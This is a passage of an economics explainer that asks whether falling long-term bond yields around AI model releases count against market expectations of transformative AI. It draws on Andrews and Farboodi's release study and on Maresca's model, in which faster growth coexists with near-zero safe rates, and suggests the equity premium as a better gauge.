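The fall in yields around AI releases does not fit the argument of Chow and colleagues, which predicts a rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found a fall when they studied 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

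Under the standard formula, this means the average release made investors expect slower consumption growth or a lower risk of disaster. Andrews and Farboodi also describe explanations in which investors expect faster growth. If the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income, the extra saving pushes rates down. AI could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

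In Caleb Maresca's model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds save more because they expect to have less to spend.

Low real rates are therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than the original argument implied, though they still count against a future in which nearly everyone expects to be much richer soon. In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20% a year. A wide gap between the expected returns on shares and safe bonds would therefore be a better sign of such beliefs than the bond yield alone. But nobody can directly observe the return investors expect from shares, only the price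 they pay.
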